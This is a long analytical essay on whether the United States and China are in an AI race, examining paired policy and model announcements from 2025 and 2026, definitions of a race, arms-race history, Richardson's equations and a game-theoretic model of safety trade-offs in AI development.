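On 29 September 2025 the US Commerce Department issued the "affiliates rule". The department keeps a list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The new rule automatically extended that requirement to any company at least half owned by a listed organisation, which immediately affected many Chinese subsidiaries.

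On 9 October China's Commerce Ministry seemed to respond with broad controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and chipmaking machines. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence even for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The ministry would review licence applications case by case if they involved advanced chips or AI with potential military uses.

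The ten-day gap is consistent with a quick reaction because China's National Day holiday ran from 1 to 8 October that year. The ministry had one working day between the American rule and the holiday, and it published its controls on the first working day afterwards.

The texts also suggest that the two measures are linked. Under the Chinese controls, the ministry would in principle refuse licences to companies on China's restricted lists and to subsidiaries in which those companies held 50% or more, the same ownership threshold as in the American rule. On 12 October the ministry complained in a statement that the United States had introduced a string of new restrictions since trade talks in Madrid in September, and it named the affiliates rule.

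Chinese officials had probably prepared most of the October package before the affiliates rule, since a worldwide licensing system is unlikely to have been designed in ten days, especially during a holiday. China had required licences for seven rare earths since April 2025, and regulations that took effect in December 2024 had already given it a legal basis for controlling foreign-made goods. The affiliates rule probably determined when officials announced the package, and perhaps a few of its clauses. Trump and Xi were also due to meet at the end of October, so China had a reason to want something to bargain with regardless of what the US had done in September.

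China had replied this fast before. It banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States on 3 December 2024, a day after a round of American chip controls. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for rare-earth exports two days after Trump announced new tariffs. Given this record, when a Chinese restriction soon follows an American one, the timing is much better evidence of a reaction than it is when a Chinese model launch soon follows an American launch.

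Later events also suggest that the two governments saw the measures as linked. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the day after the Chinese announcement. When he and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, they agreed to suspend both the American affiliates rule and China's October controls for a year.

### DeepSeek V4, GPT-5.5 and the five collisions

In the early hours of 24 April 2026, Beijing time, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying users. DeepSeek released a preview of its long-awaited V4 model the same morning. (It was still 23 April in California when OpenAI launched, which is why some lists put the two models on different days.)

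The full version of V4 has 1.6 trillion parameters, so DeepSeek didn't build it in reply to GPT-5.5. But it could have had the model ready and waited for OpenAI's release, and it could have set its prices at the last minute. Dong reports that GPT-5.5 cost $30 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of a word), double the price of the previous version, while the larger V4 model cost 24 yuan, or $3 to $4. The contrast favored DeepSeek, but the company had been undercutting American companies for well over a year and would have looked cheap next to almost any of their models.

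DeepSeek may have been paying more attention to another Chinese company, Moonshot, which had released Kimi K2.6 on the evening of 20 April. Dong counts this as the fifth time that the two companies had "collided", starting with Kimi 1.5 and R1. She writes that once or twice might be coincidence, but that by now they had developed a kind of tacit understanding. Someone in the industry told her that they were taking turns to charge and jointly surrounding the big foreign companies.

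The evidence of a link between Moonshot and DeepSeek is mostly technical. Moonshot built its K2 models on the architecture of DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek drew on Moonshot's published work in two papers in January 2026. Companies that keep borrowing each other's methods may well finish similar models at similar times, even if they never agree on a launch date.

The count of five is also hard to interpret. Dong doesn't say how close two releases must be to count as a collision, or how many releases didn't collide. The releases in the fifth collision were four days apart, which would be just outside the three-day window used earlier for American and Chinese pairs. Kimi K2.6 came out three days before GPT-5.5 by American dates, so those two do count as a pair, but Dong draws no conclusion from this.

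There were at least two launches that week that V4 could have been timed to match. Based on the actual launch dates for 2026, more than a third of all days fell close to a big American launch. Chance is the best explanation for the timing of V4 and GPT-5.5, though not by a wide margin. A gap of a few hours is more striking than one of three days, and DeepSeek could have been waiting for GPT-5.5. File timestamps or internal messages showing when DeepSeek decided to go ahead would help a lot to settle the question.

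### Autumn 2026

The autumn of 2026 brought so many announcements from both countries that it helps to set them out by date.

| Date in 2026 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | | Huawei presents a new computing cluster and gives dates for its next AI chips |
| 25 and 26 September | The White House publishes the results of Xi's visit on the 25th | The State Council publishes its version on the 26th |
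| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | |
| 20 October | | The Commerce Ministry objects to an American order against Chinese AI in civilian federal agencies |
| 16 November | The Commerce Department issues its rule on rented chips | |
| 17 November | | The Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry object to the rule |
| 19 November | The rule takes effect, and Trump meets Xi in Shenzhen | Xi hosts Trump in Shenzhen |

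Huawei made its announcement a week before Xi was due in Washington, at the conference it holds in Shanghai every September. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that the timing "underscores Beijing's confidence and ambition" (Associated Press, in ABC News, *Huawei unveils new chip technologies*, 2026). But Trump and Xi are in touch so often that an annual event can easily fall near one of their meetings. In 2025 the conference opened on 18 September, a day before the two leaders spoke by phone.

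Huawei had some freedom over what to reveal. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the two chips were due in the first and third quarters of 2027, and the company could have announced those dates in any month. The summit may have encouraged it to be bolder, but the calendar explains why the announcement came on that day.

Xi's visit produced the one clear case of coordination. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the Chinese State Council announced the same things a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), published by ChinaTechNews, quotes both texts, which are so similar that the two governments very likely agreed the wording beforehand. In both, for example, the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

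The two announcements also differed in small ways. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, wording that *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reported, while the Chinese text said "in" November. The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese text kept "AI". Beijing's Foreign Ministry said only that it "respects" the American term, according to the headline of CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The two sides agreed on the substance and the date, but each edited the text for its own public.

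The White House Accord on Super Intelligence came three days after the Chinese text. It was a voluntary agreement with the leaders of six American technology companies, and the same week Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The accord has no Chinese counterpart, so it isn't part of a pair. It may still share a cause with the dialogue, because prominent people in technology and politics had been calling for stricter regulation for several weeks.

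In October the US government told its civilian federal agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies. China's Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction" on 20 October, as China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reported. This statement is a reaction to the US order, but of the kind that takes the least effort.

American law already barred Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could rent time on such chips in other countries' data centres. The November rule is meant to close that gap. Among other things, it requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

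The interim final rule on remote access to GPUs has three dates that a Chinese event could be matched with. The press release from BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that administers export controls, is dated 15 November. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that the bureau filed the rule on 16 November and that the rule took effect on publication on 19 November.

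Trump left for Asia on the 16th and met Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, the day the rule took effect. To Beijing, the timing could look like the Mate 60 launch in reverse.

*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, gives a better explanation. American officials suspected a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The week before the rule came out, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over his ties to Megaspeed's former head, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the Commerce Department had been late to act. Congress was already pressing for tougher controls. According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as one would expect if the White House had lost patience with the Commerce Department.

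Trump then suggested that his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that's true, American officials do sometimes time restrictions with Beijing in mind, but in this case they did so to avoid a confrontation.

China replied within a day. The rule was public by 12:30 p.m. in Washington on 16 November, which was 1:30 a.m. the next day in Beijing. By that evening the Foreign Ministry had called it "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both statements were plainly reactions to the rule, but neither imposed countermeasures. Two days later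 Trump and Xi were holding hands in Shenzhen, with the dispute over AI chips still unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

### Verdicts

| Pair | Gap | Best explanation | Confidence | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mate 60 Pro and Raimondo's visit | Same day | Deliberate timing by Huawei, with the state's role unproven | Moderate | Proof that Huawei had settled on 29 August before it knew of the visit |
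| R1 and the inauguration | Same day | Chance | Moderate | Testimony from DeepSeek that it chose the day because of Trump |
| R1 and Kimi 1.5 (both Chinese) | Same day | Common cause, the Lunar New Year | Moderate | Evidence that one company moved its launch to meet the other's |
| R1 and Stargate | One day | Chance | High | Evidence that DeepSeek knew the date of the Stargate announcement |
| The two action plans | Three days | Chance, though officials may have adjusted the Chinese wording | Fairly high | Proof that the organisers moved the Shanghai conference because of the American deadline |
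| Affiliates rule and rare-earth controls | Ten days | Reaction, using plans that China had mostly prepared already | High | A Chinese document setting 9 October as the date before the American rule came out |
| GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 | Hours | Chance | Low | Records of when DeepSeek decided to release V4 |
| Huawei's chip plans and Xi's visit to Washington | One week | Chance | High | Evidence that Huawei moved its annual conference |
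| The two texts on an AI dialogue | One day | Coordination | Very high | Hard to imagine |
| Rented-chips rule and the Chinese ministries' replies | One day | Reaction | Very high | Hard to imagine |
| Rented-chips rule and the Shenzhen meeting | Same day, counting from when the rule took effect | Chance, because the Megaspeed scandal drove the timing | Moderate | Evidence that the White House wanted the rule in place for the meeting |

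## What makes a rivalry a race, and whether this is one

Most of the best-known paired announcements have more ordinary explanations than rivalry, but the United States and China could still be racing. Two rivals can race as hard as possible and still schedule every launch around public holidays. Conversely, they can respond to each other's trade restrictions within a day, as these two do, without either building better AI any sooner.

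Talk of a race is different from an actual race, since politicians can talk about a race when there isn't one, and two countries can slip into one while their officials talk about cooperation. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race to develop AI.

### Four conditions

Two countries are in a race if they meet four conditions. They share a goal that is worth more to whoever reaches it first. Each watches the other's progress, speeds up in response to what it sees, and gives up money, safety or trade to be ahead.

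Speeding up in response is the hardest condition to check, because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose China shut down its AI laboratories and everyone believed it. If the American laboratories would carry on at the same pace, to win customers or scientific glory, then they aren't racing China, even if their chief executives tell Congress they are.

Costs are easier to see, though it takes care to tell what they are for. A government may subsidise a chip factory simply because it wants chips. But if it forbids its own companies to sell chips to a rival, it loses revenue and gets no chips in return, so it must care about what the rival can do.

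To call a race "deliberate" is to claim that someone with the authority to set its pace chose that pace knowing that the rival was the reason for it. Two countries can also end up racing without anyone in either capital deciding that they should, as companies pursue customers and ministries pursue budgets while watching their foreign counterparts. Because nobody is in charge of such a race, it is much harder to stop than one that a president ordered and can call off.

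Several other things look like races from a distance:

| Case | Shared goal? | Who watches whom? | Who speeds up because of the other? | Who accepts costs to be ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race between states | Yes | Each watches the other | Both | Both |
| Arms race | Yes, military strength against the other | Each watches the other | Both | Both |
| Ordinary industrial policy | Sometimes | Either may watch | Neither | Neither, since the aim is growth or jobs |
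| Competition between firms | Yes, customers and investors | The firms watch each other | The firms | The firms and their shareholders |
| Parallel modernisation | Often | Either may watch | Neither | Neither |
| One-sided race | One side thinks so | One side | One side | One side |

An arms race is a race in which each side's gains directly threaten the other. AI has military uses, but a chatbot that handles insurance claims poses no military threat, so "arms race" describes only part of what the US and China are doing.

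Parallel modernisation is hard to distinguish from a race because the statistics can look identical. If two states each build data centres as fast as they can for their own economies, both will show steep growth, and they will probably compare themselves with each other. But they are not racing, because if one ran out of money, the other would keep building at the same speed.

The other hard case is a state that races while its rival doesn't know it. The United States built the atomic bomb partly out of fear that Germany would get there first. Germany had cut back its own work in 1942, but American investigators only learned this from captured papers in late 1944. By the definition above, there was no race for most of that time, although the American side looked like one in its expense and secrecy. The Americans still finished the bomb after learning the truth, so a one-sided race may continue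 even after the state running it discovers that its rival isn't competing. One side's fear and effort therefore can't establish that there is a race without separate evidence of the other side's behaviour.

### The argument that there is a race

American officials say openly that they want to win an AI race. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" on its cover and opens with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Marco Rubio called winning "non-negotiable" in the accompanying White House (2025) statement. David Sacks said the country had to win to "remain the leading economic and military power", according to Crowdfund Insider's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025).

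The "dominance doctrine", as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call it in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, offers one reason to think that finishing first would be worth so much. Its believers expect AI systems to eventually take over AI research, after which the leader's systems would improve faster than anyone else's and even a small lead would keep growing. The leader could then use its AI to invent weapons and defences that made its rivals' forces useless, and disarm them with little harm to itself. Believers also assume that the winner can control what it has built, which many experts doubt. A government that believed all this would have an overwhelming reason to be first. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, thinks that the contest between the United States and China is "first-past-the-post".

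But it's far from clear that the Trump administration believes it. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond that, though President Trump uses the term more broadly.) Sacks has described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", which is a contest for customers. China's State Council announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030, so the two governments do share this looser kind of goal.

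Both sides watch each other. In its plan, the White House told intelligence agencies and other departments to collect information on the most advanced foreign AI projects and to compare how far American and rival security services have adopted AI. Chinese newspapers closely follow the gap between the two countries' models, and the Foreign Ministry comments on American debates about AI. But watching each other is the easiest condition of a race to meet, and countries that aren't racing often meet it too.

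There is also good evidence that Americans speed up because of China, or at least refuse to slow down. After DeepSeek released R1, Sacks said it showed that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said the United States couldn't pause AI development without losing its edge over China. The same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked AI companies to slow down and said the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China didn't. Amodei's statement is stronger evidence than slogans about winning, because he wanted to go slower and named China as an obstacle.

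Chinese companies certainly want restricted American chips, as the renting of chips abroad and the Megaspeed affair suggest. People who believe in the race often cite this as evidence that China is in one, but companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want the best chips, and none of this shows that the Chinese state directed them. In 2025 the state publicly discouraged purchases of the H20, whereas a government in a hurry to build superintelligence would probably have taken every chip it could get. Beijing seems to have accepted slower progress in return for less dependence on a foreign supplier.

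The United States has accepted some costs to stay ahead, since export controls lose American companies a large market, but it hasn't done so consistently. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of Washington's national security experts when the administration let H20 sales resume around the time it published a plan for winning the AI race. The administration later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 too, under certain conditions. Whether these decisions count for or against a race depends on its goal. They look like a blunder if the goal is superintelligence, but they make sense if it is to win customers. Sacks has defended the approach by arguing that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own.

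### The argument that there isn't

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher, has made the best-known case against calling this rivalry a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". His claim is only about a race to superintelligence that would bring lasting dominance, so the two countries could still be rivals over chips, trade and influence.

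Transformer's article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, describes how the story spread. American worries began with China's 2017 plan. That same year, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, warned senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, a company with large defence contracts, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, using it to argue for measures ranging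 from faster data centre construction to looser copyright rules.

This is good evidence that American companies profit from the story, but the story could still be true. Its critics have preferences too, since many of them want the two countries to cooperate on AI safety. The stronger part of the case is about what China has been doing.

China's State Council set out the country's main AI policy, usually known as AI Plus, in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025). Officials are to bring AI into science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Smart devices and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on their own, should reach a "penetration rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. The policy covers crop breeding, elder care and research methods in philosophy, but never mentions AGI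 or superintelligence. According to ChinaTalk, it does not cover defence and mentions national security once, compared with 24 times in the American plan.

China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions "general artificial intelligence", but only as something to explore. Transformer reported in May 2026 that the Chinese government had made no concerted move to centralise computing power, which it would almost certainly need to do to build AGI as a state project. The sums invested are also smaller. Zhipu, the Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

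The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In China, as in the United States, that ambition belongs mostly to companies.

A public document is also weak evidence about secret aims. After Americans landed on the Moon in 1969, Soviet officials maintained for years that they had never tried to get there first, although they had built a giant rocket for the purpose. Anyone who relied on their statements would have concluded that the Americans had made up the space race. The absence of a concentrated computing programme is better evidence than a policy paper that doesn't mention such aims, because the programme would need huge amounts of chips and electricity, which are hard to hide.

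A different objection is that the real race is among American firms. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, counts two races, one between a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* presents the national contest as "a critical asset" for the companies because it brings them government support. OpenAI's and Anthropic's launches often coincided in 2026, which fits this view, and OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google if China dropped out.

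China has even more AI firms competing at home. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American firms with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. But Amodei's dilemma shows why competition at home can't be the whole explanation. Even if all the American companies agreed to slow down, some of them, and most of Congress, would still ask what China was going to do. Competition with China may now add only a little to the American companies' speed, because they have many other reasons to hurry, but it could matter much more if those reasons went away.

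### What the two governments order

The American plan and AI Plus differ a lot in tone, so it helps to ignore the tone and compare what officials are supposed to do under each.

| Subject | White House plan | AI Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Remove regulations, support open-weight models, test American and foreign models for security risks | Support basic theory, a variety of technical approaches and more efficient training |
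| Chips and computing | Speed up permits for data centres and chip factories, improve access to computing for universities and start-ups | Seek breakthroughs in AI chips and very large computing clusters, build a national computing network |
| Adoption | Set up test sites for companies, use more AI in government and the armed forces | Reach the 70% and 90% targets, set up national pilot bases, tolerate failed experiments |
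| Money | Mostly steer existing programmes, and consider giving less to states with burdensome AI rules | Increase state funding, long-term investment and government purchasing |
| Other countries | Sell complete packages of American technology to allies | Share open-source AI and help poorer countries build up their own |
| The rival | Check where advanced chips are, control more parts of chipmaking machines, press allies to do the same | No measures against a named country |

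Neither document includes a budget, so both governments leave the size of their effort unspecified. On most subjects, the documents' orders are more alike than their rhetoric. Both governments want better chips, more data, more open-source software and much wider use of AI, and either could want all of that even without a rival.

The last row is where they part. Tracking another country's chips does nothing for American productivity, so these orders are clear evidence that the White House cares about relative position. In the plan it even suggests tariffs and other penalties for allies who sell China what American companies may not. AI Plus has no equivalent. (China does restrict exports, as with rare earths, but through other policies.)

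But AI Plus also promotes computing clusters of the kind a country would need to train very large models, whatever officials intend to use them for. In a later policy for factories, translated by CSET as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, Chinese officials aim to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises, build a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem, secure the supply of the technology, and bring three to five general-purpose models into deep use across manufacturing. The phrase "globally leading" describes a position relative to other countries, even if the goal is a long way from superintelligence.

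The third document, China's *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, is mainly an appeal to other governments. In it, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes AI as "an international public good", and ANSI's summary says the plan covers infrastructure, data quality, sustainability and the digital divide. Digital Watch's *China issues action plan for global AI governance* reports that Premier Li Qiang called for widely accepted global rules at the launch. According to the Shanghai government, China's July 2026 plan continued in the same direction, and its eight areas include measures on data, access to computing power and open-source development.

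A country that writes the rules and supplies the software gains influence, so this is not pure generosity. The White House evidently agrees, since its own plan told American diplomats to "counter authoritarian influence" in international bodies. The two governments want much the same influence, and only one of them can have most of it.

### How far apart the models are

In early December 2026 the best American model had a clear lead. On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, which combines many tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each scored 62. The best Chinese score was 47, in twelfth place. Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026) identifies the model in that place as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), published two days later, names MiniMax-M4, with the same score.

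The gap was therefore 18 points, compared with 4 in January, but the two figures don't measure the same thing because Artificial Analysis changed its index in late October. It now gives 60% of the weight to questions it keeps private, and 55% to complex tasks in which a model has to work through many steps on its own. Qi notes that one Kimi model ranked fourth in the world on the old version. Since the change, according to Huxiu, the best American score has risen by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18. The new tests can't explain that six-point increase, which came from better American models.

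Other measurements from 2026 suggested that the gap was very small. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In July, Chow's *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (2026) said that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3% in early October.

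On the December index, the best Chinese model scored about 28% below the best American one. Some of the change in this gap since October must come from the tests, because a large difference in ability looks small when both models get nearly everything right, and harder questions reveal it. Time is perhaps a more useful measure. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in late November.

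The claim that Chinese models are much cheaper has also weakened. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scored 42 at $5.08.

None of these figures can show whether China is racing, because a country can race and still fall behind, or catch up without trying to while modernising for its own reasons. But the figures affect how each side interprets the other's motives.

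### Slowing down as containment

Several Chinese experts saw an attempt to hold China back both in Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 and in American officials' rejection of it. Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026) includes their comments, which were published in *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications expert, argued that officials wanted to protect American supremacy by going faster, and companies by persuading others to go slower. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running," he said. Zhou Mi, a researcher on international trade, blamed an American habit of assuming that other countries "will do to them what they would do to others".

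This view has some merit. Amodei combined his call for a slowdown with a call for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation by Chinese laboratories, so a Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that China would slow down most. But if speeding up and slowing down both count as containment, it's hard to think of an American policy that wouldn't. The experts also tied American motives to anxiety about a vanishing lead, and the newspaper cited Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7%. That explanation looks weaker now that the measured gap has widened.

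The comments show that some influential people in China believe the United States is racing, or at least trying to keep China behind. The official response was milder. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that "vicious competition" served no one's interests and called for open and inclusive development.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues concluded that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They pointed out that neither country had imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls that went with the nuclear arms race, and that China, at least in public, neither talked nor behaved as if it was trying to get there first. They also treated the H200 sales as a sign that the United States wasn't racing consistently. Their judgement about China is provisional, because they think it might feel forced to race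 if the story of a race took hold.

Rendall and colleagues' argument depends heavily on China's public behaviour, and their sources on this run only to April 2026. Some later events fit a race a little better. With China's proposed AI export controls in October and the American rule on rented chips in November, both governments are moving towards the technology controls that they had noted were absent.

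Beijing probably does not believe it is months from a decisive weapon. The Chinese proposal left DeepSeek and MiniMax free to take models abroad, which a government that held that belief would be unlikely to allow. Beijing also agreed to the AI dialogue and responded to the November rule only with words, which suggests the same.

Rendall and colleagues' judgement therefore still looks right. On superintelligence, the evidence best fits a one-sided race, pursued mainly by American companies, with their government encouraging them while allowing chip sales to China. The two countries are much closer to a two-sided race over chips and over whose technology the rest of the world will use. The clearest sign that the superintelligence race had become two-sided would be a Chinese decision to concentrate the country's scarce chips in one or two laboratories, especially if factories and hospitals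 had to wait for theirs.

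## How a race forms between two powers

A one-sided race can become two-sided even if neither government wants a race. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. The political scientist John Herz introduced the term in 1950.

### The security dilemma

No higher authority is sure to step in if one state attacks another, so each has to provide for its own defence. Suppose one state buys weapons purely out of caution. Its neighbour can't be sure of that motive, and most weapons that can defend a country can also attack one, so the neighbour arms too, also out of caution. The first state now faces a better-armed neighbour and buys more, and both end up spending a great deal of money without becoming any safer.

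A security dilemma can arise without anyone making a mistake, but in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Robert Jervis explained how a common mistake turns it into a spiral. Leaders know their own intentions are peaceful and assume the rival knows this too. When the rival arms in response to their buildup, they conclude that it must have hostile plans, since they think it has no reason to fear them.

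Jervis later added that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart because a model that finds software flaws for people who repair them can find the same flaws for people who want to break in. Experts disagree about whether AI makes attack easier. Rendall and colleagues report that some fear AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers and so remove the enemy's ability to strike back, while the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect these weapons. AI is also harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can easily disagree about who is ahead.

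### Racing against a lead that did not exist

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile, and in October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. American intelligence agencies had few ways of seeing inside the country and forecast that it could have hundreds of these missiles within a few years. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the "missile gap".

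By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the American estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The Soviet Union actually had about four in service, and the United States had several dozen.

The United States kept building anyway and had 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. That year the Defence Secretary, Robert McNamara, said the country wouldn't have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans. The Soviet Union, which really was behind, put missiles in Cuba in 1962 and then built so many at home that it had more land-based missiles than the United States by the end of the decade.

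The false estimate was only one cause, because the American armed forces also had their own reasons to want missiles. The air force, which would operate most of them, produced the highest estimates of the Soviet number. But Khrushchev's boasts, which were meant to hide his weakness, clearly backfired by helping persuade a richer rival to build faster.

An American official who counts Huawei's chips for 2027 as already installed is repeating the error of 1957 on a small scale.

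### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and Quaker who had driven an ambulance in the First World War, described an arms race with two equations. If x and y are the two states' levels of armament, then

yearly change in x = k·y − a·x + g

yearly change in y = l·x − b·y + h

The terms k and l measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms. The terms a and b measure how much the burden of a state's existing arms discourages it from buying more. The terms g and h are what each side would add even if its rival had no arms, for reasons such as ambition or an old grievance.

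In the simplest case the two sides are identical. Let a = 0.5 and g = 1, start both from zero, and update the levels once a year:

| Year | Each side's level if k = 0.3 | Each side's level if k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 57.3 |

With k = 0.3, growth stops at a level of 5, where 0.3x − 0.5x + 1 = 0. If k rises to 0.6, each side's reaction to its rival outweighs the burden of its own arms, so growth never stops.

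If k is 0.3 but each side believes the other has twice as much as it really has, both will behave as if k were 0.6. This misperception alone then makes a rivalry that would have settled down continue indefinitely.

In these equations, the outcome also depends on whether both countries react. If the United States reacts strongly to China (k = 0.6) while China ignores the United States (l = 0), China settles at 2 and the United States at 4.4. Both levels grow without limit only when k × l is larger than a × b, which here means l above about 0.42. A country that overreacts to an indifferent rival wastes money, but it doesn't start a spiral unless the rival also reacts strongly enough.

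For AI, x might be the compute a country devotes to its most advanced models. The reaction term k would be the extra compute it adds in response to its rival's. The term a would cover things like high costs, electricity shortages and public opposition, and g would be everything companies build for customers or out of scientific curiosity.

The equations fit AI only loosely, however. Missiles cost a government money, whereas a successful AI model earns money and helps its developers build the next one, so a country's existing AI may speed up the growth of its AI. In that case a would be negative, and growth would continue even without a rival. Companies also make most of the decisions, and nobody has measured k. The evidence is thin even for weapons. Richardson found that military spending by the two European alliances before 1914 fitted the equations very well, but he had only four yearly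 changes to fit.

### Trading safety for speed

Richardson's equations describe how much each side builds, but not how carefully. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of how carefully teams work when they compete to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win safely as to win itself, and at e = 1, it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

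Suppose that two teams know each other's skill, that the leader is ahead by Δ, and that the leader chooses a safety level s, which is its chance of a good result if it wins. The other team can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it values the outcome at s × (1 − e), where e is the share of a good result's value that it loses when the leader wins. It stops chasing when s − Δ is no more than s × (1 − e), so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, up to the maximum of 1, without being chased.

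With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety is only 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity cuts that chance to 60%. If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Knowing more about the competition makes matters worse, which surprised Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Take two bitter rivals, with e = 1, whose skills are random numbers between 0 and 1. If neither knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both know everything, it averages 67%, because the leader can see how close its rival is and cuts safety to stay in front. More competitors also raise the risk. With three teams that know nothing, it is again 67%. (Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, though few of them could afford to compete today.)

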